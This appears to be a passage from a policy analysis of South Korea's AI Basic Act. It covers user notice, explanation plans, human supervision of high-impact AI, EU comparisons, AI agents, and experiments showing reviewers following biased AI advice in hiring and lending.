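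Suppose the city is choosing between the AI controller and a conventional, rule-based one. Article 16(3) favours the AI controller once the association has confirmed that it uses AI, even if nobody has assessed its effects on residents. Article 35(2) helps only if a rival offers another AI controller that has been assessed. The city can go further than either article requires by making a full assessment a condition of the tender and reading it before signing the contract.

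## What users must be told and what must be explained

The AI Basic Act sets separate duties for telling people that AI is in use and explaining what it did. Under Article 31(1), operators must notify users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact AI. Under Article 34, they must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results. For example, a lender can give the required notice in one sentence without explaining why it refused a customer's application.

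The penalties differ too. Cooley lists failure to notify users among the breaches that can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$21,000). A missing explanation plan is not on that list, so it could lead to a fine only if the company defied an order to correct it.

### Prior notice

The notice has to come before the user relies on the product or service. For a loan, that should mean before the customer applies, since notice in the refusal letter comes too late to affect her decision to apply. The same article requires notice for generative AI, whose suppliers must also label its output.

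The Decree lets operators choose how to notify users. Park lists packaging, contracts and terms of use, manuals, on-screen messages and notices on the premises. Shin & Kim report that, for services at a physical site, the ministry's transparency guideline calls for placing the notice where people can see it before they use the service. A lender could meet this with a sign at the counter where customers apply, but not with one by the exit.

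Users are much more likely to see the message with some of these methods than with others. A sentence on page 14 of the terms appears to satisfy the rule as well as one above the "Apply" button. Park says the Decree turned a duty to notify users into a general duty to disclose. That is a fair description, because a company can print the information on a box without checking that it reaches anyone. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook advises companies to decide whom to tell, where and how for each service, instead of using the same wording on every screen.

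This invented notice would probably be enough:

> This loan service uses high-impact AI.

According to Shin & Kim, the notice must tell users that the service runs on high-impact or generative AI. "We use smart technology" would therefore fall short, and "we use AI" might too, so the notice for a high-impact service should include the words "high-impact".

The notice leaves out almost everything a customer would want to know. She can't tell whether the AI decides or only advises, what information it uses, or how to object. In its guideline on operators' duties, which is not binding, the ministry asks deployers to try to cover much of this, including the AI's role, the degree of automation, the extent of human involvement and the effect on the user's rights. A lender that followed the advice might write:

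> We use high-impact AI to score loan applications. Your score depends on your income, debts and repayment history. A loan officer makes the final decision. You can ask for an explanation or object to the result by calling the number below.

This version is four short sentences, so lack of space does little to justify using the first one. The sentence about the loan officer also has to be true, and making it true is harder than writing it.

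### When no notice is necessary

Lee Kwang-wook mentions two exceptions: the use of AI is already obvious, or the operator uses the AI only in its internal work.

The exception for obvious use makes sense for a recruitment firm that sells "AI screening" to employers. But an operator should apply the exception to each use of AI separately. A customer who types questions into a lender's chatbot obviously knows she is dealing with AI, but she may not know that a different model is scoring her application.

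The exception for internal work suits a power company whose engineers use its own AI to balance the grid, because customers don't deal with the system and would gain little from a notice on their electricity bills. The exception is a poor fit when the result goes to someone outside the company, as with the bank that says it provides no AI.

Neither exception affects a rejected job applicant, since the ministry does not count her as a user. Park contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which requires businesses to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. The contrast is weaker in practice for now because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, according to Lee Kwang-wook.

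### What the explanation plan covers

Article 34 requires operators to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final result and the main criteria behind it, and for providing an overview of the training data. It does not require them to give each person an explanation. Cooley's summary goes further than Article 34 by stating that operators must provide a "meaningful explanation" of outcomes. That wording is closer to the general principle in Article 3.

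The draft operator-duties notice would let operators decide which matters they need to explain to users. Deployers would then tell users, on a website or in writing, which department handles requests and how to make one.

In its guideline, the ministry recommends more detailed explanations when more is at stake. If a result substantially affects someone's rights, as a refused loan does, the ministry recommends explaining that particular decision. A general explanation of how the system treats a group of cases, or how it works overall, is enough for results with little effect.

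The ministry's template for the training-data overview covers the size, format, source and make-up of the data, and how the developer collected and prepared them. Its example is a fictional hiring system trained on 20,000 interview videos, where 65% of the people in the data were men. However, the ministry treats the overview as the developer's internal record and lets the developer choose what to pass on, so a woman whom the system scored badly might never learn about this imbalance.

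Park argues that what makes a good explanation depends on the kind of AI. People affected by hiring or lending systems need to know the criteria, while explanations of safety systems should cover safety standards, test procedures and incident records. He is right about systems such as the dosing controller at the waterworks. A resident would learn more from a list of last year's faults than from the sensor reading that set the chlorine dose at 3 a.m. Article 34, however, lists the same three subjects for explanation for both kinds of system.

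### How far "technically feasible" goes

Article 34 requires explanation only as far as is technically feasible, which allows for the difficulty of explaining neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. A neural network combines its inputs through millions or billions of numeric settings, so its developer can reproduce a score exactly without being able to state a rule that produced it. The ministry therefore says in its guideline that operators do not have to explain every basis for the AI's judgment.

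It is less clear which parts of the explanation the words "to the extent technically feasible" limit. In Park's translation, they come straight after the final results and before the criteria and the training data, so they could limit only the explanation of results. The ministry appears to apply them to the whole duty. The narrower reading would help users, because technology rarely prevents a company from describing criteria or data. For example, a company that trained a loan model knows which facts about customers it used.

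Operators must give some explanation under either reading, even if their model is hard to trace. The ministry's checklist covers whether they have an alternative when they cannot apply techniques for explaining the model. One option is to change a single input, run the model again and record how much the score changes. Another is to keep a list of the factors behind each result, which the ministry suggests as a basis for explanations.

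For images, a company can produce a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. The guideline's medical example uses this technique for software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. The map shows a doctor where to look, but not why the marked areas suggested pneumonia.

Explanations involving text need more caution, because a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any result, including a wrong one. The hypothetical hiring system highlights sentences from a candidate's answers to support its score. A recruiter can check that the candidate said them, but those sentences may have had little effect on the score. The supplier could test this by deleting a highlighted sentence and scoring the answer again, and if the score barely changes, the highlight is misleading.

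A company can also avoid some of the difficulty of explaining results by choosing a simpler model. The ministry lists switching to a more interpretable algorithm as an example of reducing risk but does not require it. A lender could therefore pick an opaque model for a small gain in accuracy, then rely on the feasibility limit when a customer asks for reasons. Article 34 does not specify when to judge feasibility, but it would be fairer to judge it from the moment the lender chose the model.

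### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender accepts that it is a deployer and that its customer is a user. The lender refuses the customer a loan, and she asks why. The table compares two possible replies, using invented figures.

| Part of the explanation | A reply that tells her little | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The AI found your application unsuitable. | The AI gave you 580 points. We lend from 620. |
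| Main criteria | We considered many financial factors. | Repayments would take half your income, and you paid your credit card late twice this year. |
| Training data | The AI learned from a large amount of data. | The AI learned from 200,000 loans made from 2018 to 2024. Few went to self-employed people. |
| Limits | AI can make mistakes. | The score is less reliable for people who, like you, recently became self-employed. |
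| Who decided | We reviewed your case carefully. | A loan officer read your application and agreed with the AI. |
| Next step | Please contact us with any questions. | Send any corrections by 30 June, and a different officer will look again. |

Article 34 lists the subjects in the first three rows. The other rows follow the ministry's advice to explain the system's limits, make clear who makes the final decision, and have a procedure for objections.

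A useful reply from the lender gives the customer something to check. If it cites late payments that belong to another person with the same name, she can prove the mistake. The lender could also tell her what would have changed the result, for instance that cutting her existing repayments from 1.2 million to 800,000 won a month would have raised her score to 625. It should add that it can't promise the same result in future, because the model may change before she applies again.

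Lenders have a legitimate interest in keeping some details private, because someone who knew the exact weight of every factor could copy the model or tailor an application to it. The reply in the right-hand column reveals no weights. In the ministry's medical example, the company's lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets before it is sent. This is a better safeguard than a vague reply.

The same example contains a disappointing model answer. When a customer asks whether the training data favour particular groups, the company replies that its data on certain groups or diseases may be less varied and that it is monitoring the problem. It does not name the groups or diseases, so a doctor could not use the answer to decide how far to trust a result for a 90-year-old patient.

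### Who can ask for an explanation

Under the draft notice and the guideline, explanations are for users. According to the ministry, users are entitled to an explanation if they ask through the official procedure and do not abuse it. The ministry gives 60 days from written notice as an example of a time limit, but does not make clear whether that limit applies to the user's request or the company's answer. In the medical example, the sample answers are for medical staff, not patients.

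The hiring example is less consistent. It defines an objection as a request for an explanation or review by an applicant or a customer company, but it assigns the supplier's support team to answer customer companies. The supplier also trains employers' staff once a year to receive applicants' objections, explain results and carry out reviews. This division of work is sensible because the employer is in contact with the applicant. But the employer has no duties under the Act, so an applicant gets an answer only if the employer chooses to give one or its contract with the supplier requires it.

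Applicants would have good reason to ask, because the hypothetical system makes the final hiring decision automatically even though its user guide forbids employers to reject anyone based on the AI's result alone.

Article 3 is the only provision on explanation that applies to affected persons. According to an English summary on the Vietnamese legal website phapluatphattrien.vn, they must receive "clear and meaningful explanations, within technical and reasonable limits" of the main criteria and principles behind an AI's final results. A summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, also lists affected persons as the recipients. The principle therefore covers patients and job applicants too. It does not mention training data, and companies could argue that an explanation would cost too much to be "reasonable".

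The principle does not specify who must give the explanation, by when, or what happens if nobody does. The Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the heading of Article 3 as "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and no article title in its list refers to an individual right to an explanation or a review. Titles alone are weak evidence, but the ministry's guideline also contrasts privacy law, which gives people rights over fully automated decisions, with the AI Basic Act, which puts a duty on operators. The guideline refers to users' "right" to ask for explanations, but it is not binding and cannot create such a right.

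The Act therefore appears to give nobody a right to an explanation that they could enforce themselves, which supports APC's complaint about weak remedies.

A court or the ministry could still use Article 3 to interpret Article 34, and decide that an explanation plan for a hiring tool is inadequate if it ignores applicants. A company that promises explanations to affected persons in its published plan would also find it hard to refuse to give them later, because Article 34 requires it to carry out the plan.

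### The September 2026 bill

A bill now before the National Assembly would create the missing right, at least for public services. Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other lawmakers introduced it on 2 September 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (2026). Citizens could demand an explanation of an AI's judgment, object to it, have it reviewed and ask for redress. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections.

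If a welfare agency refused someone a benefit based on an AI's result, she could then ask for the reasons herself. Under the ministry's reading of the current Act, the agency is the user, so the supplier's explanation plan is meant to help the agency. The right to a review would probably matter more to her, since an explanation alone doesn't restore a benefit. If the agency ignored her, she could turn to the body with the power to order corrections.

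The bill would apply alongside the AI Basic Act as a special law on public services and citizens' rights. It covers AI in health, education, finance, labour, welfare and disaster safety. Finance and labour include many private businesses, and it is unclear whether a bank or a private employer would have to answer requests. If the rights apply only to public services, they would not help the applicant whom the car-parts manufacturer rejected. The government's plan to have the AI Basic Act protect affected persons would help her more.

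ZDNet Korea reported the bill's introduction on 3 September and no later step, so companies should treat it as a proposal.

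## What human supervision the Act requires

Article 34 of the Act covers human supervision in one short phrase. *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, translates it as "ensuring human management and supervision of high-impact AI". The phrase does not specify how many people must supervise a system, what they must look at or when they must act. The instruments below the Act add some of this detail, but most of it is in non-binding documents.

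| Requirement | Where it comes from | Binding in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| People manage and supervise the AI | The Act | Yes |
| The operator publishes the supervisor's name and contact details | Enforcement Decree | Yes |
| Criteria for when a person can step in | Draft operator-duties notice | No |
| A way to stop the system at once or change how it works | Draft operator-duties notice | No |
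| A plan for regular inspections | Draft operator-duties notice | No |
| Training in what the system covers and how well it performs | Draft operator-duties notice | No |
| Sample triggers, inspection intervals and ways to undo an update | Guideline on operators' duties | No |

Even if the ministry adopts the notice, its requirements will still only be recommendations.

### The named supervisor

The Decree requires operators to publish the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises each high-impact system. Baker Botts described the draft rule's purpose as "a clear line of accountability". A deployer needs its own supervisor even if the developer already has one, so in the hiring example the software company and the recruitment firm would each have to name someone.

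The Decree sets no requirements for this person's training, rank or working hours. A lender could name a manager who never reviews loan files. The supplier of the waterworks' dosing controller could publish only an office telephone number, though a careful supplier would add one that a technician can call if the chlorine level falls at night.

According to the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, companies do not have to hire a specialist to supervise the AI. An existing employee can do it alongside other work, as long as the company has clearly defined the criteria for stepping in and the employee's authority to do so immediately. This is good advice, but it would be more useful in the Decree, where it would be binding.

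Publishing an employee's name may expose her to anger from people who have been refused a loan. The Decree's only exception, for trade secrets, would not cover a name. A shared telephone line or mailbox would probably count as contact details and would give her some protection. The legal duty remains the operator's, but a named employee who has no power to pause the system could still get the blame for decisions she cannot change.

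### Stepping in, stopping and undoing

Under the draft notice, operators decide during development when a person can step in and how that person can stop the system or change its operation. The guideline recommends automatic alerts when a result crosses a set threshold. For a large language model, it suggests starting with a broad criterion, such as harm to people or society, and narrowing it for the product. A supplier of a hiring chatbot might narrow it to discriminatory questions.

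Companies that build on a freely downloadable model may not be able to use internal signals such as a confidence score. The ministry advises these companies to base their criteria on the model's outputs instead, and to have people check and correct results before anyone uses them.

The guideline's template for operators includes three sample triggers:

- **Low confidence:** an image system is 85% sure of its answer but the threshold is 95%, so a person adjusts the threshold or sensitivity by hand.
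- **No answer:** the AI reports that it cannot decide, so a person writes the answer and the company uses it for further training.
- **Large sums:** before a transaction of 1 billion won (about US$700,000) or more, a person checks the result and approves it.

The first response is odd because lowering the threshold to 80% would stop the alert without anyone looking at the image. A person should check the image first, and change the threshold only if many alerts turn out to be false.

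The first two triggers also depend on the AI detecting its own uncertainty. A model that wrongly refuses someone a loan with 99% confidence would set off neither, and most personal loans are far too small for the third. In a better example for lending elsewhere in the template, the system pauses when a decision could have a major effect on a user, such as a loan decision, and sends the case to a senior person for approval.

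The template includes restoring an earlier, stable version of the model after an error. Neither this nor stopping the system reverses decisions already made. If a lender's system has refused 900 applicants because of a faulty update, the lender also has to find those people and reconsider their applications. Its supervision plan should make someone responsible for that.

### Inspections and training

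Once a system is in use, the draft notice requires a plan for regular checks on errors and declining performance. The guideline's template suggests these intervals:

| Check | Interval |
|---|---|
| Whether performance has drifted as conditions changed | Monthly |
| Security weaknesses | Quarterly |
| Unusual inputs or outputs | As soon as monitoring detects them |

A monthly check for drift could suit a hiring tool that scores a few hundred people a week, but it would be far too slow for a controller that sets chlorine doses, where the third kind of check matters most. The ministry's example of good practice is AlerTiger, a system LinkedIn built to watch its AI models in real time and send alerts, though someone still has to be available to act on them.

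The draft notice also requires training but does not specify who should receive it. According to the guideline, developers should train deployers to run the system, and should try to cover common faults such as bad inputs, biased data and breakdowns. Deployers only have to try to train users. This works poorly for the waterworks. The city is the user, so the supplier's duty to train is weakest for the city's technicians, who are at the controls and are the people most likely to have to stop the controller.

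One of the ministry's examples of training comes from Genesis Lab, a Korean company that sells AI video interviews and regularly surveys and interviews applicants and recruiters about its product. Their feedback may help the company improve the product, but collecting it isn't really training, because it doesn't teach recruiters when to distrust a score.

### Approving, watching or reviewing afterwards

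People can supervise AI in three main ways. A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system and interrupt it if necessary, or review its work afterwards. Engineers often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

**Having a person approve each decision** suits loan refusals. Someone wrongly refused a loan can lose a home, while waiting a day for an answer usually does little harm. Each file concerns one person and contains facts that a reviewer can check. Human approval can help take a system out of the high-impact class, but the classification guideline still treats some loan reviews that AI significantly influences as high-impact.

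**Watching and interrupting** suits an AI system that monitors a reactor and adjusts its cooling. The system may process thousands of sensor readings a minute, so nobody could approve every adjustment. An operator watches a summary instead and takes over if something looks wrong.

This works only if the warning leaves the operator enough time to respond. If a fault would become dangerous after ten minutes, and the operator needs four minutes to diagnose it and two to act, the alarm has to sound within the first four minutes. As with the dosing controller, stopping the AI must also hand control to a safe backup.

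**Reviewing afterwards** suits much of the routine work at a water treatment plant. A controller that adjusts the coagulant dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day. One slightly wrong dose rarely matters, so a chemist can compare the day's record with laboratory samples the next morning and look for trends.

The same arrangement would be dangerous for chlorine, because untreated water could reach people's homes before the chemist arrives. For chlorine, the controller needs fixed limits and an alarm that calls staff immediately. Many systems will need a mixture like this.

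The Act and the Decree let the operator choose between constant and occasional intervention. The guideline does too, but advises basing the choice on the risk. It also states that supervision does not have to be round the clock. This is reasonable for a hiring tool, but a reactor control room should still be staffed at all times.

The first two arrangements fit the draft notice easily. The notice requires a means of immediate intervention, so reviewing afterwards would not satisfy it unless someone could also stop the system at once.

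The third category is different in the guideline's own list of arrangements, which draws on an international standard and a World Economic Forum document. It includes systems that decide with no human involvement, such as those that order spare parts for an airline or recommend products. Their inclusion in the list does not permit operators to run high-impact AI without human involvement, because Article 34 requires people to supervise it.

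Some organizations have people check only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. The guideline's example is an agency of the National Health Service, which the guideline places in the United States, though the service is British. The agency's software extracts text from documents, including about 54 million paper prescriptions a month, and people check the low-confidence results.

This can work well for reading handwriting, because a smudged word often produces a low score. It is riskier for loans, because a model trained on few self-employed borrowers may still assign high confidence to its predictions about them, and reviewers would then never see its mistakes.

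### 84 seconds a file

Suppose a lender uses AI to assess loan applications, accepts that it is an operator and promises that a person will review every file. It receives 1,200 files a day and has four reviewers, who each read files for seven hours.

4 reviewers × 7 hours × 3,600 seconds = 100,800 seconds

100,800 seconds ÷ 1,200 files = 84 seconds a file

This assumes no breaks, phone calls or slow computers during those seven hours. If a reviewer takes 10 seconds to open a file, 15 to read the AI's score and reasons, and 14 to record a decision, she has 45 seconds for everything else. That may be enough time to notice a missing payslip, but not to find out whether the late payments on an applicant's record belong to someone else with the same name.

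The lender could still truthfully tell customers that a loan officer looks at every application. To make the review more useful, the lender could hire more loan officers or choose more carefully which files they read. The table assumes that the AI recommends refusing 240 of the 1,200 applicants and that a careful review takes about six minutes.

| What people review | Files a day | Reviewers | Time per file |
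|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, with the present staff | 1,200 | 4 | 84 seconds |
| Every file, carefully | 1,200 | 18 | About 6 minutes |
| Refusals only | 240 | 4 | 7 minutes |
| Refusals and a sample of approvals | 280 | 4 | 6 minutes |

The last option is probably the best use of four people. Every applicant who faces a refusal gets a careful review, and checking 40 approvals helps the lender find loans that customers cannot afford to repay. But those 40 are only about 4% of the 960 approvals, so the reviewers could easily miss a rare problem. The lender would also have to stop claiming that a person reviews every application.

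Even with enough time, a reviewer can't check the model's result if she sees only a score of 580 and the words "high risk." She also needs the applicant's documents, the main reasons for the score and a list of the model's known weaknesses.

She also needs **competence** in both lending and the AI. An experienced loan officer may recognise an unusual but safe income, but she may not know that the model performs badly for people who recently became self-employed unless someone tells her.

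Finally, she needs the **authority** to overrule the AI in practice. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a ten-minute memo, each disagreement takes her as much time as seven other files, and a reviewer with a daily target will soon learn to agree. She needs to be able to change one applicant's result, not just stop the whole system, because she will rarely want to shut down the lending service.

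The Korean documents cover these needs unevenly:

| What the reviewer needs | The Act and Decree | Draft notice | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Supervision to match the risk, but nothing on workload |
| Information | Nothing specific | Training about the system | Records of past results, and tools to compare inputs with outputs |
| Competence | Nothing specific | Training about the system | Training in limits and common faults |
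| Authority | A named supervisor, but no stated powers | A means to stop the system or change how it works | Clear authority to step in, and a way to correct results |

Eichen summarises the deployer's role as ensuring "meaningful oversight" by staff who have diagnostic tools and can override the system. This fairly describes the guideline, but the binding rules require much less. A lender could name a supervisor, give its reviewers 84 seconds per file and argue that it has done everything the Act and the Decree expressly require.

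The ministry could reasonably reply that a reviewer with no real chance to notice a mistake is hardly supervising. That argument should succeed if the reviewer gets two seconds per file. The outcome is harder to predict at 84 seconds, because no binding rule sets a standard for the lender or a judge to apply.

The Decree could require operators to record how many cases each reviewer handles, how long the reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the AI. These figures would make an impossible workload easy to see, but they would not prove that reviewers catch mistakes, which experiments can test better. A fixed minimum review time, such as five minutes a file, would be a mistake because some applications need 30 seconds and others need an hour.

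### How the EU rules compare

The Future of Privacy Forum lists Korea's supervision duty beside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI. The EU law itself sets out its duty in far more detail, although the two look similar in a one-line summary. Article 14 mainly governs how a provider designs a system, while Article 26 applies to businesses that use the system, such as the car-parts manufacturer.

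| Point | EU AI Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Providers must make effective oversight possible | Developers set criteria and build a means to step in (draft notice) |
| Level of oversight | Must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its use | Operators choose a level to suit the risk (guideline) |
| Understanding the system | Supervisors must be able to understand its limits and notice faults | Training (draft notice) |
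| Over-reliance | Supervisors must be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust AI too much | No equivalent |
| Interpreting results | Supervisors must be able to interpret the output correctly | Tools for examining results (guideline) |
| Overruling a result | Supervisors must be able to ignore, override or reverse it | People can check and correct results (guideline) |
| Stopping the system | Supervisors must be able to interrupt it safely | Emergency stop or similar (draft notice) |
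| Two-person check | Required for some biometric uses | No equivalent |
| Who supervises in use | The business using the AI assigns people with competence, training, authority and support | The operator, which on the ministry's reading is usually the supplier |
| Problems during use | The business using the AI monitors it, reports serious risks and suspends use | The deployer can pause, restart or disable it (guideline) |
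| Publishing the supervisor's name | No equivalent | Required (Decree) |

The most important difference is who supervises the AI once it is in use. Under the EU rules, the car-parts manufacturer would have to assign a capable recruiter to oversee the ranking tool and give her the authority to reject its rankings. In Korea, the duty applies to the software company and the recruitment firm. Neither employs the manufacturer's recruiters or sets their workload. They can build an override button and offer training, but they can't make the manufacturer give its recruiters time to use it.

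A supplier could deal with part of this in its contract, for instance by limiting how many applications each recruiter may handle in a day, but customers might well choose a competitor without such a limit. A legal duty on employers would avoid that problem because it would apply whichever supplier they chose.

The EU rules do not mention reviewing time either, but a rejected EU applicant could argue that a recruiter with 84 seconds per file lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The Korean rules contain no similar phrase.

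#### Over-reliance on AI

The EU's rule on over-reliance concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough thought. Providers must supply the system in a way that lets supervisors remain aware of this tendency. The rule is fairly weak, since a provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. Still, companies can learn from it that human supervision can fail even when the supervisor has every power she needs.

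The Korean ministry drew on Article 14 of the EU AI Act when it wrote its guideline. The guideline lists the parts it used, including those on understanding a system's limits and stopping it. The list omits the parts on over-reliance, overriding a result and two-person checks. The ministry gives no reason for these omissions, but the guideline does cover correcting results elsewhere.

The preface to the Korean government's ethics principles of 21 August 2026 lists excessive dependence on AI and weaker human autonomy as concerns for individuals. But this is a concern about society in general, and it does not require a lender to warn its reviewers that they may rely too much on AI. The ministry is already revising the guideline and could easily add a sentence on over-reliance.

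#### Two-person checks

The EU's two-person rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a database. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. Separate checks matter because a second officer who sees that the first has agreed may agree too.

The comparable use on the Korean Act's list is the analysis of biometric information for criminal investigation or arrest. Article 34 requires the operator to provide human supervision, but if a camera system wrongly matches a passer-by with a wanted man, the Act doesn't require a second person to look at the match before police act on it.

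The two laws differ less than they seem to, because EU or national law can waive the EU's two-person check for police, border, migration and asylum work if the check would be disproportionate. Police work is the area that Korea lists. Even so, the EU requires two people by default and a legal reason for using fewer. Korea would be sensible to copy this rule, since a second look at a photograph takes a minute or two and a wrongful arrest can do lasting damage.

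#### The EU's postponed dates

Companies do not have to follow most of these EU rules yet. According to Lee Kwang-wook, a recent amendment moved the start date of the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The basic rules on telling people they are dealing with a chatbot were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2026.

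Korea's brief supervision duty came into force almost two years before the EU's more detailed one will apply to hiring and lending. Nobody can therefore show yet that the EU rules lead to better supervision, but they are still a good checklist for a company that sells in both markets. A reviewer's screen that meets the EU's Article 14 would also cover most of what the Korean guideline recommends, although the company would have to add the supervisor's name and contact details.

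### AI agents that act in many fast steps

All three arrangements are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions instead of giving one answer. A lending agent might collect an applicant's documents, ask other companies for data, calculate a score, send a refusal and update the customer's record. If it takes 40 steps in two minutes, a supervisor has an average of three seconds to review each one.

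Jung Jun-hwa, the National Assembly researcher who spoke at the November seminar, said that a person who checks an agent's work only at the end may find that the harm has already happened, 김 reported. But if a person has to approve every step, there is much less reason to use an agent. In the lending example, 40 approvals of 20 seconds each would take more than 13 minutes, for a task that the agent could finish in two.

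An emergency stop does not help much either, because the agent may already have sent the refusal by the time the supervisor realises it opened the wrong person's file. Jung added that when an agent acts this quickly, it is hard to tell afterwards which step went wrong. He wants companies to keep records that would let an investigator reconstruct the sequence.

His answer to the dilemma is to decide in advance which tasks need a person's check before the agent acts and which it can handle alone. He did not set out a full list, but a lender might divide the work like this:

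| The agent's action | Human check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the application | None | Changes nothing |
| Calculates a score | Sample afterwards | The lender can correct it before it affects anyone |
| Asks another company for data | Before the first request of each kind | Personal data may leave the lender |
| Sends a refusal | Before every refusal | The applicant may lose a home |
| Reports a missed payment to a credit agency | Before every report | Other lenders may act on it |

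With this division, the supervisor might make two or three decisions per application instead of 40. Each decision would still need enough time, so the agent would not solve the problem of the 84-second file. It might make the problem worse if it prepared applications faster than people could review them.

The guideline's trigger for transactions of 1 billion won is a simple check of this kind, but an agent could bypass it by accident. For example, 100 payments of 10 million won each would total 1 billion won without triggering the check. A limit for agents should therefore cover the daily total as well as the size of each payment.

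One of the summer's amending bills, introduced on 25 June 2026 by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven other lawmakers, takes a similar approach. According to 안, it would have operators set the scope of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks and malfunctions from connecting the agent to outside systems. For example, a lender might let its agent read credit records but not change them.

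Unlike human supervisors, limits like these work as fast as the agent and are not affected by fatigue. But they stop only actions that someone thought to forbid. An agent allowed to send letters could send 500 wrong refusals without exceeding its authority. The bill would work best alongside a rule requiring a person to approve any action that seriously affects someone and is hard to reverse.

Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, and eleven other lawmakers introduced a second bill on 21 July. It would require public bodies that use AI to carry out a security review first, control what the AI can access and prevent leaks of public data. This could stop a welfare agency's AI from reading files it doesn't need, but it would not ensure that anyone checks the agency's decision to end a person's benefits.

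## Experiments on whether human supervisors catch AI errors

Human supervision protects people only if the supervisor notices when the AI is wrong and does something about it. Researchers have tested this in hiring, lending and medicine, often by giving participants wrong or biased AI advice and counting how often they follow it. Participants catch some errors but miss many, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice.

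Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It causes two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A loan officer who refuses a customer because of a bad score, despite payslips that contradict it, makes an error of commission. A waterworks technician who ignores a strange smell because the dosing controller has raised no alarm makes an error of omission. Researchers call the opposite fault, rejecting good advice, under-reliance, or algorithm aversion when it comes from a general distrust of algorithms.

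Doubts about human oversight predate the Korean Act. In 2022 the US scholar Ben Green reviewed policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people could not reliably provide it. He added that a nominal supervisor could make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Walter (2023) objected that the draft EU AI Act ignored human error, and wanted to rely on human monitors only where there was proof that they prevented harm. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the final EU law explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, which partly meets Walter's objection. Later experiments support the doubts about people's ability to supervise AI, but excessive trust is not always the reason they fail.

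### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the few large tests with working professionals, recruiting 1,411 people from human resources and banking. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for doing a job. They then received a small loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained AI models on the results. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

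Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the other 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as the others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat preferred women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants.

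But participants often disagreed with the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who had none. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. The label fits the low rate of agreement, but discrimination is still a concern, because even a weak influence can shut out many people if it always favours the same group and a bank makes thousands of decisions.

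The professionals' stated preferences affected whom they chose, but by about the same amount with or without an AI. The data therefore support a weaker claim than the researchers' further conclusion that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

### Choosing between equally good applicants

People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 adults in the United States through an online platform. Many had some hiring experience, but they were not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview.

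Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of choices with a white majority for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| What the simulated AI recommended | Choices with a white majority |
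|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Mostly candidates from the other group | 25% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 9% |

Without biased advice from the AI, people treated the groups about equally. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices a lot when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for these jobs.

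This result reflects badly on human supervision, but it concerns a particular kind of error. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant rejecting a better one. Using its advice to break a tie is reasonable in any single case, and the bias becomes visible only over many cases. A recruiter who reads one file at a time cannot see that pattern, however careful she is, so someone has to compare the results for whole groups of applicants.

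Reviewers may also miss obvious mistakes. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of the experiment's 2,300 trials (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, and a lender's reviewer with 84 seconds per file has little more time.

The two hiring experiments had different results on how closely people follow AI, and they differ in too many ways to show why. The European participants were professionals with money at stake, and the applicants they assessed differed visibly in education and income. But in both experiments, a biased AI shifted human decisions towards its own bias.

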